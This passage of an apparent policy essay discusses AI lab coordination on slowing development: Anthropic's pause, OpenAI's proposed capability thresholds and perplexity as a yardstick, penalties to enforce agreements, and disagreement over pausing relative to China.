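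Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic's work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a training run and would have spent those weeks on fine-tuning anyway. Another thought that a fake pause would be egregious and that someone inside the company would expose it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, who could settle the question if the company lets them publish what they see.

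### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, Siddiqui reported. He accepted that a shift toward safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries. These measures would make it easier for companies to see what their rivals are doing.

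The most specific proposal came in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay. Altman and Brockman call for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) can become. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

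OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity is a single number that takes little computation, and companies could compare their models directly if they all used the same unseen text. But it is a poor measure of particular dangers. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they carry out a cyberattack, and a model that gets better tools after training becomes more capable while its perplexity stays the same. A shared limit based on perplexity would therefore also need specific tests for weapons and hacking.

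An agreement could help in either version of the game. If g is small, it would give each company the confidence it needs in the others. If g is large, it would have to include a penalty that made breaking the agreement unprofitable. With g at 1, the penalty would need to be more than 0.5, and larger still if cheats often went undetected. OpenAI's proposal does not include a penalty and, as Constantin notes, does not specify where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. Until someone settles those points, supporting the proposal requires OpenAI to give up very little, so it is weaker evidence of willingness to make sacrifices than either of the company's pauses. Legal duties could supply the penalty, at least within one country.

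An agreement limited to American companies would not cover Chinese developers. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations on an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but also supports coordinating with China on safety. They disagree largely about how much time safety research needs. A lead of 6 to 12 months is plenty of time to build a filter or secure a data center, but would be far too short if making superintelligence safe takes a decade.
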